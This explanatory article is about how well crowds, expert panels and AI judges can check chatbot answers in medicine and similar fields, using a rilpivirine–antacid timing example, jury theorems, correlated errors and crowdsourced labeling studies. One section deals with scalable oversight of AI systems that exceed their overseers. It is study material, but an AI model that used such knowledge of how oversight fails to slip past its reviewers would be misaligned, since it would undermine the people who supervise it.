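# Crowds and expert panels as checkers of AI outputs in medicine, law and other specialized fields

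## What does it mean to check an AI output, and who can do it?

Checking an AI output means working out whether an AI system's answer is correct, complete enough and safe to act on. People now ask chatbots questions about medicine, law, science and mathematics, often because they lack the knowledge to answer them alone, and that same lack often leaves them unable to judge the reply. The checker can be one professional, a small panel of specialists, a large number of people with no credentials in the subject, or some mixture of these with other AI systems. These arrangements differ in how often they are right, how easily an interested party can manipulate them, and how much they cost.

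### One answer and four checkers

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Performance comparison of large language models for medication counseling*, put 55 medication questions from a Beijing hospital to the free versions of five chatbots. One question was about taking rilpivirine, an HIV medicine, with antacids, which are heartburn remedies sold without a prescription. ChatGPT's answer was to leave two hours between them. The reference answer, prepared by two pharmacists with more than twenty years in HIV care, was four hours.

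Under the US label, *EDURANT (rilpivirine) tablets* (2018), patients should take an antacid either at least two hours before rilpivirine or at least four hours after it. ChatGPT's two-hour gap is therefore long enough only if the antacid comes first. The pharmacists' four-hour gap is safe in either order, but longer than necessary if the antacid comes first. The US treatment guideline gives the same timing in its table *Drug-Drug Interactions*, and adds that people on the injected form of the drug do not need to adjust anything.

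The patient could check part of the chatbot's answer. The US government's patient page on rilpivirine, *Drug information*, includes a warning to follow instructions about antacids carefully, but it doesn't give the number of hours to leave between the two medicines. A patient sheet from Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York, gives the hours in plain words, and a patient who finds it can see that the chatbot's answer doesn't match. It is harder to tell from a patient sheet how much the mismatch matters. But the patient knows things that nobody else in this example knows, such as which of the two medicines comes first in the day and whether the HIV drug is a tablet or an injection.

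A general practitioner can open a clinicians' reference such as the AIDS Education and Training Center's *Rilpivirine* and learn that the rule exists because the body needs an acidic stomach to absorb the drug. The same page rules out proton pump inhibitors, a stronger class of acid reducer, altogether. That should prompt the doctor to ask whether the patient's "antacid" is really omeprazole, a proton pump inhibitor, which the chatbot never asked. The doctor's check depends on the accuracy of the source, though, and the source may be another AI. OpenEvidence, an AI search tool for clinicians, has almost two-thirds of US physicians as active users by its maker's count. According to the UW–Madison School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026), it too has given wrong dosing advice, for a heart medicine.

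A pharmacologist would learn more from the label. A footnote distinguishes interactions tested in clinical studies from those that are only predicted, and the antacid interaction is predicted. The closest tested case is famotidine, a longer-acting acid reducer. It did not change the level of the HIV drug rilpivirine when taken twelve hours before it, but lowered the level when taken two hours before. A pharmacologist can use this to judge how reliable the antacid figures are and to estimate how much one badly timed tablet would matter compared with a year of badly timed tablets.

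The thousand strangers could find the hospital's sheet as easily as the patient could, and if enough of them looked, a vote would probably catch the mismatch. If most of them answered from memory, the vote might well miss it, because "leave two hours" is a common rule of thumb for antacids and other medicines. Adding voters who hold the same mistaken belief does not help (statisticians call such shared mistakes correlated errors). And nobody would read the footnote about predicted interactions unless someone in the group knew to look for it.

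### Crowds, panels and reference answers

A crowd is many people, mostly without credentials in the subject, whose separate judgments are combined by some rule. An expert panel is a few people chosen for their credentials or track record in the subject, who may judge separately or together. Huang and colleagues used a panel to grade chatbot answers. Two clinical pharmacists with more than ten years' experience scored every answer without knowing which model it came from, and a third, more senior pharmacist decided whenever their scores differed by a point or more.

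That procedure for settling differences is an aggregation rule, a way of turning many judgments into one verdict. Other examples are majority votes, weighted votes and averages. The choice of rule can change the verdict even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose 600 of the thousand strangers think the two-hour answer is fine and 400 think it is wrong. The answer would pass under a simple majority, but not under a rule that holds back any answer to which a quarter of voters object. It might also fail under a weighted vote that gives more say to people with a good record on earlier drug questions.

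To measure whether a verdict is right, researchers need a reference standard, the answer they treat as correct. In the Beijing study, the two senior pharmacists wrote it from the 2024 Chinese treatment guidelines and the drugs' package inserts. Ceylan, Ekin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating a large language model (ChatGPT-5) for detecting potential drug–drug interactions*, took theirs from UpToDate, a commercial database, and called it a "reference comparator" rather than a definitive gold standard. The caution is sensible, because a checker who correctly insisted on "two hours before or four hours after" would lose marks against a reference answer of a flat four hours.

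### Four different jobs

The word "checking" covers at least four jobs, and someone who can do one of them may be no use at another.

Detecting an error requires the least knowledge, because a checker needs only one reliable fact that contradicts the answer. The patient with the hospital sheet has such a fact.

Judging how serious the error is takes other knowledge. According to the rilpivirine label, the drug could stop controlling the virus, and the virus could become resistant to it and possibly to related drugs, so a mistake about heartburn tablets could leave a patient with fewer treatment options later. Nobody could guess that just from the difference between two hours and four. Professionals use graded scales for this, such as UpToDate's, which runs from B (no action needed) through C (monitor) and D (consider changing the treatment) to X (avoid the combination). Assigning a grade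 also takes judgment. *Screening for Potential Drug–Drug Interactions in Patients Receiving Anticoagulant Therapy* compares three standard databases on the same 107 interactions and finds that 65 are classed as major in Micromedex but only 17 in Lexicomp.

Choosing the better of two answers can be easy even for someone who could not grade either on its own. Doubao, another of the chatbots in Beijing, warned against taking the two medicines at the same time and recommended waiting more than two hours between them. This is plainly more careful than ChatGPT's reply, but it would still let a patient take an antacid three hours after rilpivirine, which is too soon. A preference is therefore weak evidence that the preferred answer is good, and careful studies record preference and quality separately. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a beginner, an advanced and an expert rater compared ChatGPT's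 and physicians' answers to 70 real drug queries, noting which answer they preferred and whether each was correct. Two other investigators picked out the errors that mattered most clinically.

Certifying an answer as safe to use is much harder than finding an error in it. A reviewer looking for an error can stop at the first one, but certification requires ruling out every harmful error, including omissions, for the particular person who will act on the answer. The advice "two hours before or four hours after" is accurate but still dangerous for a patient who calls omeprazole an antacid. A signature from a reviewer who could not have found the problem may be worse than no signature, because other people will then check less carefully. *READY or Not* (2026), a paper on deploying AI agents in companies, argues that mandatory human oversight can give false assurance when the reviewers are not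 able to do the checking.

### What agreement between checkers can prove

Inter-rater agreement is how often independent checkers reach the same verdict. Researchers often report it, partly because it requires no reference standard, only two people and a set of answers.

The raw percentage can mislead. Imagine that two pharmacists each review the same 100 chatbot answers and either pass or flag each one:

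| | B passes | B flags |
|---|---|---|
| **A passes** | 82 | 8 |
| **A flags** | 8 | 2 |

They agree on 84 answers out of 100, which sounds good. But each of them passes 90% of everything. If both had handed out their verdicts blindly at that rate, they would both have passed 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the answers and both flagged 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so they would have agreed 82% of the time by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It takes the agreement beyond chance and divides it by the most that was possible beyond chance:

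κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here that is (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.11. The two pharmacists barely agree on the important question of which answers to flag.

Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect, 0 when it is no better than chance, and negative when it is worse than chance, as it was for the four databases in *Herbal medicine use disclosure, database-flagged potential herb-drug interactions*. Huang and colleagues use a common set of labels: under 0.20 is slight, 0.21 to 0.40 fair, 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 substantial, and anything higher almost perfect. These labels are only a convention. When Ceylan and colleagues compared ChatGPT-5's severity grades with UpToDate's for 84 intensive-care patients, the grades matched for 55 (65.5%). The kappa was 0.19, which is slight on Huang's scale but which Ceylan and colleagues called poor.

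Checkers can have a high kappa and still be wrong. Suppose 20 of the 100 answers contain a dangerous error, and both pharmacists learned the subject from the same outdated handbook. Both flag the same 8 bad answers and pass the rest. Their agreement is 100%, their kappa is 1, and 12 dangerous answers go out to patients. AI judges, models that grade the output of other models, can have the same problem. Huyen points out in *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us* that a judge can be highly consistent because it makes the same mistakes every time.

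Disagreement between two checkers limits how accurate they can be, though high agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy. On a yes-or-no question with a right answer, one of them must be wrong whenever they disagree. The pharmacists in the table disagreed on 16 answers, so they made at least 16 mistakes in 200 verdicts, and their average accuracy is at most 92%.

### Accuracy, capture and cost

Accuracy, sensitivity and specificity are three measures for comparing a crowd with a panel or a single doctor. Accuracy is how often a checker's verdicts match the reference standard. It is not enough on its own, because if 10 answers in 100 are wrong, a checker who passes everything scores 90%. It is more informative to measure sensitivity and specificity separately. Sensitivity is the share of wrong answers the checker catches, and specificity is the share of sound answers the checker passes. Low sensitivity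 is the greater danger to patients, but low specificity is also a problem because people stop listening to a checker who flags everything.

Resistance to capture is how well the arrangement withstands influence from anyone with a stake in its verdicts. A company that sells a medical chatbot could choose and pay the pharmacists who grade it. An organised group could join an open crowd in large numbers and vote together. Accuracy measured when nobody was trying to influence the result is a poor guide to accuracy in either situation.

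Checking is limited by money, speed and coverage, which is the share of outputs needing a check that get a verdict in time to matter. The two raters in Beijing each gave 1,375 scores to assess 275 answers, which a popular chatbot can produce in moments. A correct verdict doesn't help someone who has already taken both medicines. *READY or Not* credits research on AI oversight with the idea that supervision is an expensive resource that somebody has to budget. An organisation with ten pharmacists and a million answers has to treat it that way.

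### When nobody can mark the answer

In the rilpivirine example, the right answer was already written down. Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems when there is no such answer because the system is more capable at the task than the people responsible for it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) describes two emphases in how the term has been used. Amodei and colleagues (2016) focused on making good use of limited human oversight, while Bowman and colleagues (2022) focused on supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills. Both difficulties occur in practice. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that an AI agent can work faster than a person can review, or outside the reviewer's expertise. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) sets a demanding standard for any solution: it must stay reliable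 even when the overseer cannot reproduce the reasoning under review. In Huyen's account, experts are then no longer the gold standard, and there may be no reference answer to compare the output with. Most proposals use AI to strengthen human judgment, for instance by having two systems debate in front of a judge. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still lists, among the open research questions, how to keep oversight reliable when the humans involved make systematic errors.

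### Human claims and AI outputs

Most of the evidence on crowds as checkers concerns claims people made in social-media posts, news stories and encyclopedia articles. Forecasting research mostly concerns predictions about world events. The long record on doctors and lawyers also comes largely from checks of human work, such as second readings of scans and tissue samples, or appeals against other judges' rulings. Evidence about AI outputs is newer. It includes gradings of chatbots' medical and legal answers (like the one in Beijing), studies of how professionals respond to a machine's suggestion, and experiments in which AI systems help a person judge another system's work.

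It is unclear how far the older findings apply to AI outputs. A person who doesn't understand drug interactions will often show it through a vague phrase or a misspelt drug name, which a crowd can notice without knowing any pharmacology. But a chatbot's wrong answers tend to read as smoothly as its right ones. Huyen gives the example of a book summary. Anyone can reject a garbled summary, but you might need to read the book to check a coherent one.

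## When should many judgments beat one good one?

Combining many judgments works well when each person is more likely to be right than wrong and people make different mistakes. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, proved the classic result of this kind in 1785. Both conditions are harder to meet on specialized questions than on everyday ones.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The theorem applies to a group that decides by majority vote on a yes-or-no question with one correct answer. It assumes that every member has the same chance of voting correctly, and that this chance is above one half. It also assumes that members' errors are independent, so one member being wrong doesn't make another more or less likely to be wrong. Under these assumptions, a larger group (with an odd number of members, to avoid ties) is more likely to be right than a smaller one, and its chance of being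 right approaches 100% as it grows. People pool several doctors' separate diagnoses in the hope of gaining accuracy in this way.

Take three people who are each right 60% of the time. All three are right with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.432, because any one of the three could be the person who is wrong. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time. For n members, the same sum runs over every possible majority:

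P(majority right) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, for every k above n/2

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of n.

| Members | Majority right if each is right 60% of the time | Majority right if each is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 41 | 90% | 10% |

On a yes-or-no question, a majority vote of 41 independent people who are each right 60% of the time can match one specialist who is right 90% of the time. If each person is right slightly less than half the time, the vote is much less accurate than a single member, so the best group has one member.

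On a question with two possible answers, a person who knows nothing and guesses is right half the time. To do worse, people need a belief that favors the wrong answer. Specialized subjects are full of rules of thumb that can mislead people this way because they fail in particular cases, such as "Leave two hours between the medicines."

Specialists can also be right less than half the time. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, asked art professionals to estimate the prices of 90 twentieth-century artworks. For a piece worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of pricing it above $30,000, but a majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. The professionals all knew that expensive works are rare, which is useful knowledge, but a vote counts it again for every voter.

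Something similar can happen with AI systems. Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, tested five open AI models on 35 yes-or-no questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level knowledge. The models' average accuracy ranged from 10% to 28%. Taking the majority of 25 answers from the same model gave between 9% and 29%. The scores were low partly because the exam's makers had filtered out questions that leading models of the time could answer, and newer systems have since overtaken these five. The lack of change after voting is still informative, because if a model's 25 answers had been independent and each had a 28% chance of being right, the majority would have been right only about 1% of the time. Accuracy stayed near its starting level because each model mostly repeated its answers.

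### Shared mistakes

People can make the same mistakes without talking to each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out that a secret ballot stops one vote from influencing another but does not make the votes statistically independent. Voters who have read the same misleading report or learned the same method may still tend to be wrong together.

Suppose 80% of the questions a crowd faces are straightforward, and each person gets those right 70% of the time. The other 20% are traps, which each person gets right only 20% of the time. Overall, each person is right 60% of the time, as before. A majority of 41 will get nearly all the straightforward questions right and nearly all the traps wrong, so it is right about 80% of the time, not 90%. A crowd of 41,000 would also be right 80% of the time, because adding voters makes the crowd surer of its wrong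 answers to the traps without correcting them.

A formula from survey statistics gives a rough measure of how much these shared errors cost. If n judges' errors all have the same variance, and each pair of judges has an error correlation of r, the average of their errors varies as much as the average of this many independent judges:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Averaging n independent errors divides their variance by n. If the errors have correlation r with each other, the variance of the average is larger by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)r, which is the same as having fewer judges. With r = 0.2, 41 judges are equivalent to 41 / (1 + 40 × 0.2), or about 4.6, independent judges, and a thousand are equivalent to 4.98. The equivalent number never exceeds 1/r, which here is 5.

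Kohli (2026) applied this formula to a panel of AI judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asking nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another. On the main set of 1,000 items, their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine counted as about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Independent judges of the same quality would have been unanimously wrong on about 0.02% of such items. Kohli estimates that a panel of human annotators would count as 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges on the study's three sets of items. This comparison favors the humans because the reference standard was the majority view of a hundred annotators, so a mistake that most of them shared didn't count as a mistake.

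Better judges are not necessarily more independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared AI judges on choosing the better of two chatbot responses. Ten judges built from five small open models counted as about 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so they counted as only 1.4. Choosing leading models from different companies didn't help much, because they shared about as many errors as three models from Google did.

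Putting the effective number back into Condorcet's table does not give the crowd's actual accuracy. In the example with the traps, the correlation is about 0.17 and the 41 people count as 5.3. Five independent people who are each right 60% of the time would produce a correct majority 68% of the time, but the crowd of 41 is right 80% of the time. Hossain and colleagues give the same warning. In their results, a mixed panel of eleven models counted as 3.8 judges and was right 91.5% of the time, while the three leading models counted as 1.4 and were right 93.3% of the time. The effective number is a good guide to how much weight to put on agreement, but it isn't enough to determine whether a large mixed panel beats a small good one, because that also depends on how good the members are and which questions they get wrong together.

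### What disagreement is worth

When the answer is a number and the group takes an average, there is an exact relation between the crowd's error and its members' errors:

crowd's squared error = average individual squared error − diversity

Diversity here means the average squared distance between each person's estimate and the crowd's average. Suppose a medicine lowers the level of another drug by 40%, and three people estimate the drop at 36%, 45% and 48%. Their average is 43%, which is 3 points too high, so the crowd's squared error is 9. The individual errors are −4, 5 and 8, and their squares average (16 + 25 + 64) / 3 = 35. The estimates are 7, 2 and 5 points from the crowd's average, so the diversity is (49 + 4 + 25) / 3 = 26. Subtracting the diversity from the average individual squared error gives the crowd's squared error, 35 − 26 = 9.

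For any set of numerical estimates, the squared error of the crowd's average is never greater than the average squared error of its members. Each person's error is the difference between their estimate and the crowd's average, plus the crowd's own error. If you square that sum and average it over everyone, the cross terms cancel because differences from an average add up to zero. This leaves the crowd's squared error plus the average squared difference, which can't be negative. Majority votes have no such guarantee, as the art professionals showed.

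Two variations on the example show why the identity does not mean that a group should seek out disagreement for its own sake.

| Estimates (true value 40) | Average individual squared error | Diversity | Crowd's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36, 45, 48 | 35 | 26 | 9 |
| 45, 46, 47 | 36.7 | 0.7 | 36 |
| 6, 45, 48 | 415 | 366 | 49 |

The people in the middle row are about as good individually as those in the top row, but they all err in the same direction, so averaging gains them almost nothing. In the bottom row, a wild guess of 6 has replaced the estimate of 36. Diversity has gone up by 340, but the average individual squared error has gone up by 380, so the crowd is worse off than before. Disagreement helps when it comes from people who are roughly as good as each other and wrong for different reasons. (Community Notes, the volunteer fact-checking system on X, looks for a related kind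 of variety by requiring agreement between people who usually disagree, a rule called bridging.)

### Giving good judges more say

If some judges are better than others, an obvious fix is to give their votes more weight. When errors are independent and each judge's accuracy is known, the best weight for a judge's vote on a yes-or-no question is the logarithm of the odds that the judge is right, ln(p / (1 − p)). A judge who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41. The better judge should therefore outweigh five of the weaker judges if they all vote the other way, but not six.

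Another fix is to leave out the weaker judges. Three independent judges who are each right 80% of the time produce a correct majority 90% of the time. If two judges who are right 60% of the time join them with equal votes, the figure drops to 87%. The weaker judges do better than chance, but their votes can still overturn a correct majority among the stronger ones. Kohli saw this in a panel of nine AI judges, where removing any one of six particular judges made the panel more accurate. The best single model also clearly beat the whole panel on two of the three sentence tasks, with 84.2% accuracy against 77.7% on one of them.

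The evidence on weighting AI models is mixed. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) observes that a plain majority vote ignores the models' accuracy and the correlations between their answers. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, tried to use both. Fifteen models gave probabilities for 254 yes-or-no questions from a prediction market, a site where people bet on future events. Douven fitted weights on the 160 older questions and tested them on the 94 newer ones, where the weighted combination beat every individual model and the simple averages. In Kohli's study, by contrast, weighting each judge by its accuracy raised the panel's score on the main task only from 72.0% to 72.2%. One likely reason for the difference is that Douven's fitted weights could allow for models making the same mistakes. Accuracy weights still count three equally accurate judges three times, even if all three make the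 same mistakes.

Weighting checkers by past performance can also mislead if they had the answers in advance. Some of Douven's older questions had been settled before the models' training data ended, so a model could have seen the result. The large commercial models appeared 35.8% better than the small ones on the full set of questions, but 8.9% better on questions that no model could have seen answered.

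### The surprisingly popular answer

Building a track record requires similar questions with known answers. Prelec and colleagues wanted a rule that could find an informed minority on a single question, without track records. They asked people for their own answer and for a prediction of how others would answer. The rule picks whichever answer gets more support than people predicted.

Their standard example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, but the capital is Harrisburg. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues work through the case with made-up numbers. Suppose 80% of people say yes and expect 95% of everyone to say yes. The other 20% know the capital is Harrisburg and say no, but they expect 80% to say yes because Philadelphia is more famous. The average prediction for "yes" is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 80% = 92%. Only 80% said yes, so "no" got 20% when people predicted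 8%. The correct answer, "no", is therefore the surprisingly popular one.

Prelec and colleagues explain why this should work by imagining two worlds. In one, Philadelphia is the capital and 90% of people say yes. In the other, it isn't, and 60% say yes. A majority says yes in both worlds, so a majority vote can't distinguish them. People who are unsure which world they live in will predict that between 60% and 90% say yes. If the real figure is 60%, it falls below their predictions, which indicates that Philadelphia isn't the capital. Asking people how confident they are doesn't solve the problem. Prelec and colleagues prove that two questions with opposite correct answers can produce the same votes and confidence levels, so no rule that uses only those could get both right.

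The study tested the rule on 490 questions, all answered by human judges. The rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. The gain was largest on state capitals (48% fewer errors) and much smaller on general knowledge (14%). The rule also agreed with the correct answers better than the alternatives did when dermatologists judged whether 80 skin lesions were benign or malignant.

The method needs some people to know the truth and the others to have a fair idea of what everyone thinks. In the example of the thousand strangers and the HIV drug, suppose 10% know the four-hour rule and say that the chatbot's two-hour answer is wrong, but expect 90% to accept it. If the remaining 90% expect 97% to agree with them, the average prediction is 96.3%. Actual acceptance is lower, at 90%, so the method correctly rejects the answer. But if the uninformed expect only 85% to agree with them, the average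 prediction drops to 85.5%, and the method accepts the wrong answer on the same votes. If nobody in the crowd knows the four-hour rule, there is no informed minority for the method to find.

AI models don't seem to meet these conditions reliably. With the rule, individual models answered between 8% and 29% of the 35 exam questions correctly, about the same as without it. *Consensus is Not Verification* gives contradictory results for the five models pooled together. Its main text reports that the rule pointed away from the correct answers on those questions, while an appendix reports large gains. More generally, the paper found that the models were better at predicting what other models would answer than at identifying the correct answer.

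### How a novice can choose between experts

Weighting and selection both assume that somebody can tell who the good judges are. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asks how a novice could do this when two apparent experts contradict each other and the novice either has no opinion on the subject or doesn't trust it enough to decide between them. He offers five cues: the arguments the experts make, how many other experts agree with each, their credentials and standing with people who can assess them, their interests and biases, and their track records. Goldman was writing about people, and the cues are not equally reliable for judging a chatbot, because fluent writing can imitate some of them much more easily than others.

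Arguments are the easiest evidence of expertise to imitate. A novice usually can't check an expert's premises, but can notice when one expert answers every objection and the other doesn't. Goldman treats this as real but inconclusive evidence of greater expertise. Quick and smooth replies are weaker evidence, since a well-coached witness can produce them too. These cues work with people because having an answer ready usually takes some knowledge of the subject, but a chatbot replies smoothly to everything and can nearly always produce a rebuttal, whichever side it is defending.

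Agreement is also cheap to produce. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. A thousand followers add nothing to the guru's word, however reliable the guru is. What matters is whether the second expert is more likely to agree when the first is right than when the first is wrong:

P(second agrees | first is right) / P(second agrees | first is wrong)

For a blind follower this ratio is 1, and the second opinion is worthless. Figures from Hossain and colleagues give a rough idea of the ratio for leading AI models. If two judges are each right 92% of the time on two-way choices, with an error correlation of 0.56, the second agrees about 96% of the time when the first is right and about 60% of the time when the first is wrong. The ratio is about 1.6, compared with 11.5 for independent judges of the same quality. Agreement raises the chance that the two are right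 from 92% to about 95%, compared with 99% for independent judges, so asking a second chatbot helps, but much less than it feels like it does.

In *When experts disagree*, Coady agrees with Goldman that simply counting experts is often a bad idea, but argues that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions is not true in general and that the formal proof relies on an illegitimate assumption. The calculation for the two AI judges doesn't depend on who is right, because it uses measured errors.

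Goldman treats credentials as a form of agreement, since a licensing body vouches that someone has mastered the field's methods. A chatbot can adopt a doctor's tone and vocabulary without that mastery or a license. It can also have real exam scores, which are evidence, but they have the same problem as Douven's older questions if the exam was in the training data.

Interests are harder to judge. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of nonprofit-funded studies reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. A patient can ask who pays a doctor, but can't see whether the commercial interests of the company that trained a chatbot affected its answer. The chatbot can also look disinterested because it draws no fee and has no career to protect.

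Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence, and they are the hardest cue to fake in conversation because they depend on what happens afterwards. Few people today could work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see. An astronomer who keeps getting such predictions right must know something the rest of us don't. The same test works for a mechanic, and for a chatbot that helps fix a car, as long as it still runs the model that produced the record. It works much less well for the advice about rilpivirine, because if the drug stops controlling the virus months later, the patient may never learn that a heartburn tablet was the reason.

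## Can people without the expertise check specialized work?

Crowds with little training can match specialists at labeling medical images if experts set up the task. They do much worse at judging written answers, which are closer to what people get from a chatbot.

### Labeling medical images

Duggan, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Gamified Crowdsourcing as a Novel Approach to Lung Ultrasound Data Set Labeling*, asked users of a phone app to look for B-lines in lung ultrasound clips. B-lines are bright streaks running down from the lung's surface that are a sign of congestion, for example from heart failure. Users labeled each clip as having no B-lines, separate ("discrete") B-lines, or thicker ("confluent") ones. The full set had 2,384 clips from 203 emergency patients. Six experts each labeled the same 393 clips, and their majority verdict became the reference standard. Users trained on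 195 of these clips and were tested on the other 198.

Anyone with the app could join and compete for small cash prizes totaling $1,100. The app mixed in clips that already had a label and showed users the correct label after they answered. A user's votes counted only while that user was getting at least 80% of recent labeled clips right. That left 114 of the 426 users and about a third of the 99,238 votes. The majority vote among those remaining matched the experts' verdict on 87.9% of the test clips. Individual experts matched that verdict 85.0% of the time on average, ranging from 77.2% to 90.9%.

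This comparison favors the experts, because each of them helped decide the verdict they were measured against. When Duggan and colleagues compared each expert with the majority of the other five, the experts' average fell to 80.8%, against 87.4% for the crowd. But the crowd also had an advantage, because its members had practiced on labels from the same six experts and could learn that panel's habits. An answer that matches the panel's can still be wrong about the patient's lungs.

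The overall score also hides a weakness:

| Experts' verdict | Test clips | Crowd matched it | Average expert matched it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No B-lines | 138 | 99.3% | 91.5% |
| Discrete B-lines | 36 | 50.0% | 63.9% |
| Confluent B-lines | 24 | 79.2% | 79.2% |

A checker who answered "no B-lines" every time would have scored 70% on this test. The crowd's lead over the experts came entirely from the clips without B-lines. It mislabeled half of the clips with discrete B-lines, although there were only 36 of these, so its gap with the experts on them could be due to chance. If the three categories had counted equally, the crowd would have scored 76.1% and the average expert 78.2%. But when the comparison also leaves out each expert's own vote, the crowd leads by 76.9% to 71.2%.

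Calling this a lay crowd is also questionable, because about 45% of the users reported medical experience, and those users cast 65% of the votes that counted.

The same is true of Kentley, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *Agreement Between Experts and an Untrained Crowd for Identifying Dermoscopic Features*. They used the same app, and half of the 190 users who gave details were physicians or medical students. Users looked at magnified images of moles and melanomas and said whether a feature such as dots, lines or blood vessels was present, not whether the mole was cancerous. The researchers began with 31 features, but experts agreed poorly on most of them, so they merged them into nine broader ones and dropped three of those. They also excluded anyone who got less than 83% of the validation images right.

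On the six remaining features, the typical user agreed well with the majority of five dermatologists, with median kappas from 0.71 to 0.84. On five of the six, pairs of dermatologists agreed with each other less than the typical user agreed with the majority. This doesn't mean the users were better than dermatologists, because a majority of five is more consistent than any one of its members and therefore easier to agree with.

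In *The Accuracy and Reliability of Crowdsource Annotations of Digital Retinal Images*, Mitry, Zutis and colleagues (2016) probably came closer to testing a lay crowd. They paid anonymous workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, five cents an image to mark photographs of the back of the eye as healthy or unhealthy. Individual workers caught 87% of the unhealthy images (sensitivity) and passed 71% of the healthy ones (specificity). Most workers were right more than half the time, so by Condorcet's theorem majority votes should do better, and they mostly did. In two of the three groups of workers, the majority was right on at least 90% of both healthy and unhealthy images.

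The exception was the group that had to pass a training exercise first. Its majority vote correctly identified only 15 of the 24 healthy images (62.5%). Mitry and colleagues suspect that the training introduced a bias. On a measure that considers every possible cut-off, the trained workers separated healthy from unhealthy images as well as the untrained workers did (0.94 compared with 0.93, where 1 is perfect). This suggests that they could see the abnormalities but reported them too readily, and that requiring more than a simple majority to call an image unhealthy would have removed many of the false alarms.

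### What the crowds needed from experts

These tasks had only two or three possible answers. Mitry and colleagues cite an earlier study of diabetic eye disease in which correct classifications fell from 81% to 50% when the number of options rose from two to four. Guessing explains some of that drop, because a guess is right half the time with two options and a quarter of the time with four. But more options also require finer distinctions, which crowds tend to make poorly. In earlier work by the same group, crowd workers caught at least 96% of severe eye abnormalities but only 61% to 79% of mild ones.

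Feedback seems to have helped in the lung study. The average user improved to about 80% after seeing some 75 test clips, while the experts stayed about the same. Individual users generally remained a little worse than the average expert, but pooling their votes made up the difference. Seven votes from users who had passed the 80% threshold were nearly as accurate as all the votes together.

Removing weak raters works best when the filter measures performance on the task itself. Amazon gives a "masters" label to workers who have done exceptionally well on many other jobs. In the retinal study, the masters scored 0.89 on the cut-off measure, slightly below the ordinary workers' 0.93.

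A crowd like this can extend experts' work but can't replace it, because experts must first choose categories that can be told apart and label the training and test items. In the lung study, this took each of the six experts an average of 1.7 hours. The crowd then labeled 1,991 clips that the experts had not.

The level of agreement within the crowd also helped show which of its labels to trust. When at least 80% of the votes on a lung clip agreed, the crowd's label matched the experts' verdict 96% of the time. The experts had often disagreed with each other on the clips that the crowd got wrong, so some of those clips may have had no clear answer. Duggan and colleagues suggest accepting the crowd's label when agreement is high and sending the other clips to experts.

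None of these three studies tested AI outputs. The crowds were looking at images of patients, and an image isn't written to persuade anyone.

### Judging written medical answers

In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) tested how laypeople judge AI answers. They took 150 real questions from HealthTap, a website where physicians answer the public, and had GPT-3, an OpenAI model now several generations old, answer them. Four physicians rated the accuracy of the AI answers, and 44% of the answers counted as low accuracy because most of their ratings were "maybe" or "no".

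The study recruited 300 people for three experiments. In one of them, 96 participants each read ten questions with an answer from a doctor, a high-accuracy AI answer or a low-accuracy one, without knowing which they had. They said whether the answer was valid and rated it from 1 to 5 in other ways:

| | High-accuracy AI | Low-accuracy AI | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called valid | 95% | 87% | 81% |
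| Trustworthy | 4.26 | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Complete and satisfactory | 4.03 | 3.77 | 3.55 |
| Would follow the advice | 4.00 | 3.85 | 3.68 |
| Understood the answer | 4.58 | 4.48 | 3.97 |

Participants rated the low-accuracy AI answers about as highly as the doctors' answers. The AI answers scored slightly higher, but the differences could be due to chance, except for the difference in how well people understood the answer. If these participants had been checking the AI's answers, they would have caught only about 13% of the low-accuracy ones and wrongly rejected about 5% of the high-accuracy ones, so their judgments contained only a little information about accuracy.

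One questioner asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no, because the air usually comes from a collapsed lung and the treatment is a drainage tube. GPT-3's answer was that surgery might help, but was "not guaranteed" to. That answer sounds cautious and reasonable to a reader who doesn't know where the air comes from.

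Participants also had little sense of their own limits. In another of the experiments, they guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right about half the time, as expected by chance, and were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. In the lung study, a split vote signaled that a clip was difficult, but a crowd gives no such warning when 87% of its members accept a doubtful answer.

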